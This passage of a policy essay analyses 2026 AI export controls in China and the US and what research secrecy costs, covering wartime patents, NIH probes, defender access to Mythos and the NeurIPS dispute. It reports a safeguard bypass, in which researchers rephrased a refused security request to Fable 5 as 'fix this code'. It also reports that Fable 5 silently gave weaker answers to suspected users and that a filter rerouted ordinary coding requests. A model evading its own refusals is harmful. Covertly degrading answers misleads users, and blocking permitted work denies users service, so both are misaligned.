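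The ministry says that malicious-code technology could endanger national security and "the shared security of humanity" if the wrong people obtained it (English wording from Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). It names both the state and humanity as referent objects. But the danger of malicious code does not explain a control on chip design. ChinaTalk (2026) judges that the entries on frontier models, chips and clusters mainly protect intellectual property, while those on hacking and training data mainly protect the state. Xi linked the two motives in 2020, when he said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. An official who accepts that view does not need to say whether a control is for commercial or security reasons.

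The ministry calls the revision routine and says it does not target any country. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant at Ankura China Advisors, told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance". His view has some support from ChinaTalk, which reports that no earlier revision introduced an interim registration requirement along with the draft.

This duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It also covers exports that companies had begun but not completed. Companies must register before they:

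- transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad
- license technology in China for use abroad
- let a foreign entity become the owner or actual controller of technology in China
- do anything else that the ministry specifies later

The third case would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must identify the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Someone who posts weights publicly has no single recipient or price to report. ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

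### Which models need a licence

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it.

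"Core technology" includes a model's weights, source code, architecture design, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), and methods for making training or use more efficient.

Training on "important data" is a separate ground for control. The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, instead describes a restriction on models that were both trained on important data and have at least two trillion parameters. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal contradicts this in its reading of the Chinese annex, treating the three conditions as alternatives and the data rule as a separate entry, and Akin agrees. Under the lawyers' reading, size alone is enough, so a developer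 could not escape the parameter test by leaving out important data, as Bloomberg's reading would allow.

The data entry has two exceptions. One covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and three further conditions hold. The data must not have substantially improved the ability to develop core technology in its field, the developer must have taken the necessary security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers. A model covered by either exception still needs a licence if it requires one for another reason, such as its size.

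The computing threshold matches the one in the American rule on model weights that BIS has withdrawn. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computing. Four had passed two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The parameter test covers more Chinese models because many developers use a "mixture of experts" design, which saves computing by running only a small part of a large model for each task. Several other companies have models near or above one trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion, so the test could soon cover most of the country's leading models. However, developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stay just under the threshold.

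The top-ten test is the least predictable. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. Akin reads the test as applying at the time of export, so a model could need a licence one month and fall outside the test later because competitors had overtaken it. A developer may also struggle to apply the test before releasing a model, because outsiders have not yet ranked it.

### What the draft exempts

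Whether an export needs a licence also depends on how the technology reaches foreigners. The table combines the ministry's answers with the two law firms' explanations.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls on large-model technology |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the same controls |
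| Shares AI technology that open release or a paper has already made public | Outside the catalogue's controls |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Gives a foreign customer the unpublished weights of a restricted model | Licence |
| Exports prohibited technology that is not yet public | Forbidden |

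The ministry says automatic licences would in effect let companies export as soon as they file. These licences would also be available for some joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards.

Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that it is clear what this promise means in practice. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports his warning that new paperwork could delay or prevent Chinese companies' partnerships with foreign cloud providers. Official delays would probably hurt those partnerships more than open releases, because the ministry's example of a lower-risk deployment is a company's own cloud, not another provider's.

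### A laboratory posts a paper and weights

Suppose a private laboratory in Hangzhou has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The training took 3 × 10^25 operations and used no core or important data. The laboratory wants to post the weights under a free licence, along with a paper on the model's architecture and training method.

The model is below the computing threshold but above the parameter threshold, so its weights are on the proposed restricted list. The paper may also contain listed technology, because architecture and training methods count as core technology.

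Until the catalogue changes, the laboratory does not need an export licence under the new entries, but it has to consider registering. A free licence lets people abroad use the weights, so the laboratory would be wise to register them. The case for registering the paper is weaker, because a paper normally explains a method without transferring ownership of it or licensing anyone to use it.

Once the new catalogue is in force, the laboratory would apply for an automatic licence to post the weights. Once posted, the weights would be public and outside the controls. It is less clear whether the paper would need a licence too. The exemption covers technology that papers have *already* made public, and the ministry's list of simplified cases includes open-sourcing but not the first publication of a paper. Officials might treat the paper as part of the open release, or as exempt from the moment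 it appears. A cautious laboratory would apply for both the weights and the paper, so the ministry would learn about the method before other scientists did.

The draft would forbid the export if the laboratory had trained the model on core data. If the laboratory kept the weights and sold access through a website, it would need no licence for the model. The draft therefore makes a closed online service slightly easier to offer abroad than a new open model, although the ministry says it wants to encourage openness.

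### Who approves, and what has happened so far

The two ministries write the catalogue together. The Commerce Ministry runs the registration system, and its Bureau of Security and Control received public comments, according to IT之家's summary of the announcement. In its answers, the ministry does not say which office would grant licences. ChinaTalk describes a balance of power between provincial and central authorities over approvals. This could matter to developers, since a province with a successful AI company has more reason to favour its exports than a security bureau in Beijing does.

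Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* explains that the foreign trade law also lets the Commerce Ministry temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology not listed in the new catalogue, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet.

On 22 October a social media account run by the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays the announcement, which did not name the models. Both companies had finished within a week of the new rule, so registration did not block their open releases or delay them for long. But registration only requires companies to inform the ministry, so the two cases don't show how officials would handle licences. The state broadcaster also had reason to publicise cases that went smoothly, and a company that quietly dropped a release would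 not appear in such a report.

Neither company had a model above two trillion parameters on ChinaTalk's list. They may have registered because of another entry, because their new models were larger, or as a precaution. Registering as a precaution would suggest that, in practice, the duty also affects companies below its thresholds.

Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued final rules by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the additions a proposal. This is imperfect evidence, because a law firm's note can appear long after it was written. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's note, posted on 17 November, describes the position a month earlier. If there are no final rules, the registration duty still applies and the licence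 requirements do not.

### How the American controls differ

China's draft covers the technology inside a model, including its weights, code and training methods, while the American measures of 2026 mainly governed who could use a finished model and when. The Chinese ministries published numerical thresholds and invited comments, although the top-ten test is vague and the public knows of the two registrations only through state media. The American threshold for covered frontier models is classified, and the White House has withheld its review framework. That framework leaves out open-weight models, whereas China's draft covers their first release but would make the licence automatic. An American team can normally post its own research and weights without telling the government, but a Chinese team with a large enough model must now register first. However, China's draft would let foreigners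 keep using restricted models over the internet, which the US government's June directive forbade for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

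## What does secrecy cost researchers and defenders?

The best evidence of the harm from controlling publication comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 inventions secret. The evidence on AI is newer and more limited, and much of it comes from companies and security professionals with an interest in the outcome.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

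From July 1940 the Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and hold back the patent for as long as it thought necessary. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used government archives to identify about three quarters of these orders. They covered subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, and affected roughly one in 25 patents filed during the war. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted nearly all of them at once. The main exceptions were patents from the atomic bomb project, which Gross left out of his study.

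Gross first compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that the patent office had made secret. All of the firms had held patents before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order. Patenting trends during the 1930s did not clearly differ between firms that later received many orders and those that received fewer, which makes it more likely that the orders caused the differences after the war.

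The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in a firm's chance of filing any patent in a given field if the office had made all of the firm's wartime applications in that field secret instead of almost none.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No government research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
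| Government research contractors | +12 | +9 | +3 |

The estimates for contractors are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Contractors had a customer for their secret inventions and could ask permission to share them with military suppliers. Some of the other firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks these firms more likely cut back their research, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up most among large firms, but small firms changed most.

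Secrecy also seems to have slowed other people's inventions. Because the orders ended together, an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. Gross compared how often later patents cited each, allowing for differences between fields and filing years. He found no clear effect across all secret patents. But among firms without government research contracts, later inventors were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940. The gap was widest for patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy apparently delayed follow-on work but did not permanently prevent it.

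To study commercial use, Gross searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical words from wartime patents. About 10% of the words from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the words from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The catalogues cover only one firm, and its competitors may have sold equivalent products. The total harm to the country is also uncertain, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

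The orders appear to have kept the inventions out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents became markedly more common in other patents and in books in 1945, relative to new words from ordinary patents. But this test tracks public vocabulary, so it cannot show whether German or Japanese engineers had the technology. Other wartime secrecy rules may also partly explain why the inventions stayed out of view.

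Gross's data don't measure any harm that the secrecy orders prevented, such as a radar set that German engineers never built. A historian could look for evidence of it in German and Japanese archives. Gross found more than 13,000 patents that officials had considered making secret but let through, and a study could compare how often enemy engineers matched those inventions with how often they matched the secret ones. Officials tried to pick the most sensitive inventions, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The comparison would be fairer if similar applications had gone to strict and lenient reviewers largely by chance.

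These results apply better to a compulsory secrecy law, such as the one Mark and Scher examine, than to a company's decision to withhold its own model weights. A company that withholds its weights can still sell access to the model, whereas a firm under a secrecy order could rarely show its invention to a customer.

### Scientists with ties to China

A government can discourage research without making any result secret. In the late 2010s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating whether scientists it supported had hidden ties with China. In *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied publications from 2015 to 2021 by more than 113,000 scientists. They compared American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China to those whose foreign collaborators were in other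 countries. Both groups worked internationally, so the comparison should remove changes that affected all international collaboration equally.

Jia and colleagues found that after the investigations began, scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive relative to those without, especially by measures that included citations. The news outlet KTVZ reports that citation impact fell by 10%. The decline was sharper in fields that had received more NIH money and had more joint work with China, which suggests that the investigations contributed to it.

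The pandemic complicates the estimate because China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries, which may by itself have hurt collaborations there more. But Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* reports that in the more affected fields both the United States and China published less than the rest of the world in 2019 and 2020, so part of the fall seems to have come before the pandemic. In interviews, scientists described reluctance to start or continue work with Chinese partners, and a loss of talent and laboratory access. KTVZ also reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, many of whom had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants. Some of them will have stayed and kept applying.

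CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out that limiting Chinese access to American research may be desirable for security regardless of its effect on scientific output. Publication counts don't measure how much theft was deterred. Researchers could look for Chinese patents that closely follow unpublished American grant proposals, and check whether such patents became rarer in the heavily investigated fields. Without such an estimate, the 10% loss can't be compared with any security benefit. The figure also comes from medical science and may not apply to AI, where private companies pay for much of the work.

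### What access to Mythos Preview did for defenders

The closest measurement for AI concerns Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The working paper *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, November 2026) uses public records of software flaws to compare 13 large American organisations that had the model with technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude, mainly Chinese ones such as Huawei and Lenovo.

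Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the excluded firms, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. Critics of AI-assisted searching had reason to fear that engineers would receive more reports than they could handle, but the firms with access took no longer to fix the flaws reported to them.

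Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers. The share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Most of the fall was in zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, and the share falls whenever firms disclose more flaws and attackers exploit the same number. The results are therefore only weak evidence that attacks became rarer.

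Restricting Mythos Preview also affected "bug bounty" researchers, who are paid for each valid report of a flaw in another company's software and had no access to the model. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. They were no less likely to be active in a given month. Competing with the model may have cost them some income, but it moved their effort to software that the model had not reached.

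The gains at the Glasswing firms roughly indicate what everyone else missed. They may overstate the loss for a small software maker, which has fewer engineers to check and repair what a model finds. Anthropic gave its partners free use of the model, so the estimate measures the effect of the whole programme. The estimate is also limited because Anthropic chose the partners, Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the repairs.

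The study cannot measure how many attacks Anthropic prevented by keeping the model from criminals, because criminals were not supposed to have it during the period studied. The release of an equally capable open-weight model would test this. If zero-day attacks then increased, particularly against software whose makers had never had access to such a model, the restriction had probably been preventing some attacks. The increase would also suggest that Anthropic should have given more defenders access before that release.

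### The June shutdown

Nobody appears to have measured what defenders lost when the Commerce Department's directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The shutdown caused no obvious collapse in the Glasswing firms' disclosures, which by June were more than four times their 2025 average in Mosk's monthly figures. But these figures are a poor test of the shutdown's effect, because firms often disclose a flaw well after finding it and Anthropic's older models stayed online.

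The main evidence of harm is an open letter of 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at Corridor, organised the letter. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, counted more than 30 signatories. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150, presumably because people kept adding their names.

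The letter, as SC Media quotes it, called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Like Anthropic, it argued that other models had similar abilities, and it added the Chinese model Kimi to the list. This argument weakens the signatories' own claim of serious harm, because if other models could do the same work, most defenders could have switched to them for three weeks with some inconvenience.

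Katie Moussouris, a signatory who runs a security firm, read the Amazon research behind the ban after Anthropic showed it to her. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports her account that the Amazon researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris argues that defenders need exactly this ability and that no developer could remove it without making the model worse at repairs. She was well placed to judge, having designed disclosure programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon, but Anthropic had sought her opinion and her clients are defenders.

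Moussouris also cites a precedent from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement, added "intrusion software" to its controls. The wording was so broad that it covered sharing information about flaws and live attacks. She helped negotiate exemptions for defenders, a process that took years.

Some of the signatories' predictions can already be checked. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". That was too strong, since the government lifted the controls within three weeks and both OpenAI and Anthropic still offer models to approved defenders. Security experts also warned that developers would weaken their models to avoid punishment, and this partly happened. In July, Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that Fable 5's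 new filter sent some ordinary coding and debugging requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. She gave no figure for how often this happened, and her claim that every American developer is under pressure to do the same remains a prediction.

Foreign users had fewer means of objecting. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and without any remedy under their contracts. The day after the directive, an Australian petition, *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), asked the prime minister to act. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger as mostly in the future, because attackers still get into most networks through basic failings such as unpatched software. They do not claim that the loss of access caused any break-ins, but they worry that a country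 that builds its defences on an American model can lose that model within days.

Anthropic itself had already restricted researchers. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that the company apologised on 11 June because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the company's technology. Researchers who unknowingly receive weaker answers may publish wrong measurements, whereas after a refusal they could try another model.

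Besides the weakness in Fable's safeguards, the government was reportedly worried that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. If a criminal group lost its access on 12 June and gave up an attack, the public would never know. Anthropic could estimate how often this happened by counting the accounts it had flagged for malicious use before the ban and asking other developers how many of the same people turned up on their services. If nearly all of them did, the ban prevented few attacks.

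Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, while others had to wait. A study could help measure the harm from losing access by comparing how many flaws the two groups repaired and how many attacks they suffered in the following months. The officials probably chose the most important organisations first, so the study would have to match them with similar ones still waiting. The effect of a few weeks' delay would also be hard to detect unless it was large.

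### Smaller developers and the unpublished framework

Officials did not publish the August framework for reviewing new models, though they discussed it with the largest developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear it will favour closed models from companies that took part. Customers might prefer models that the government has reviewed, and companies that release open weights did not know whether they could submit their models for review.

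The complaint that they cannot read the rules is well founded, but the claim about lost customers is a prediction by interested parties. Nolan names no smaller laboratory and gives no example of a lost sale. She also reports the opposite view, that leaving open models out will help companies trying to catch up because they can release a model without waiting for a review. Open developers could both gain time and lose cautious buyers such as banks.

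Purchasing records would show which effect was larger. A researcher could compare how often banks and federal contractors chose open models before and after August 2026, using buyers who care little about government approval as a control group. New model releases would complicate this, because a buyer may switch to a model because it is better.

The government could reply that secrecy stops developers from training models to stay just under the threshold for review. Outsiders cannot count the models that developers would have manipulated this way if the rules were public. Officials could test the claim by giving the rules to one group of contractors, withholding them from another, and asking both to build a capable model that the tests would miss. If both groups did equally well, publishing the rules would do little harm. Officials could also use the experiment to check parts of the rules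 separately, such as the threshold and the test questions.

### The NeurIPS dispute

A private organisation can also restrict publication by overestimating what the law requires. In March 2026 NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, said in its handbook that it could not provide "peer review, editing, and publishing" to organisations under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a database that included companies on the Commerce Department's export control list and others with alleged ties to the Chinese military, according to Wired's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026). The rule would have affected researchers at Huawei and Tencent, who regularly present work at the conference.

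Senior researchers quickly resigned from their roles in response, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott on 27 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reports that CAST would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS papers when assessing their work.

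The organisers apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the handbook had linked to a government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, corrected the link, and said it welcomed submissions from all "compliant institutions and individuals". This means that no American official had ordered the wider ban.

The Wire China (2026) reported in April that CAST still refused to count papers accepted for the 2026 conference, and that Chinese scholars were debating whether to submit any. The American rule had threatened researchers at sanctioned organisations, but CAST's response also penalised Chinese academics with no connection to those organisations.

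The amount of research this discouraged is unknown. A study could estimate how many authors stayed away by comparing the change in papers from Chinese universities at NeurIPS between 2025 and 2026 with the change at other leading machine-learning conferences. It would then need to trace the missing papers. If most appeared at another conference, science lost little except some in-person discussion in Sydney. If more of them appeared only in Chinese or not at all, foreign researchers lost access to the work.

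Any security benefit from the original rule would be harder to find. Huawei could have posted the same papers on its own website, so the rule would mainly have denied Huawei's researchers the reviewers' comments and the prestige of acceptance. To estimate the security benefit of denying them these, a study would have to compare papers that narrowly passed review with papers that narrowly failed, and show that peer review improves a company's later products.
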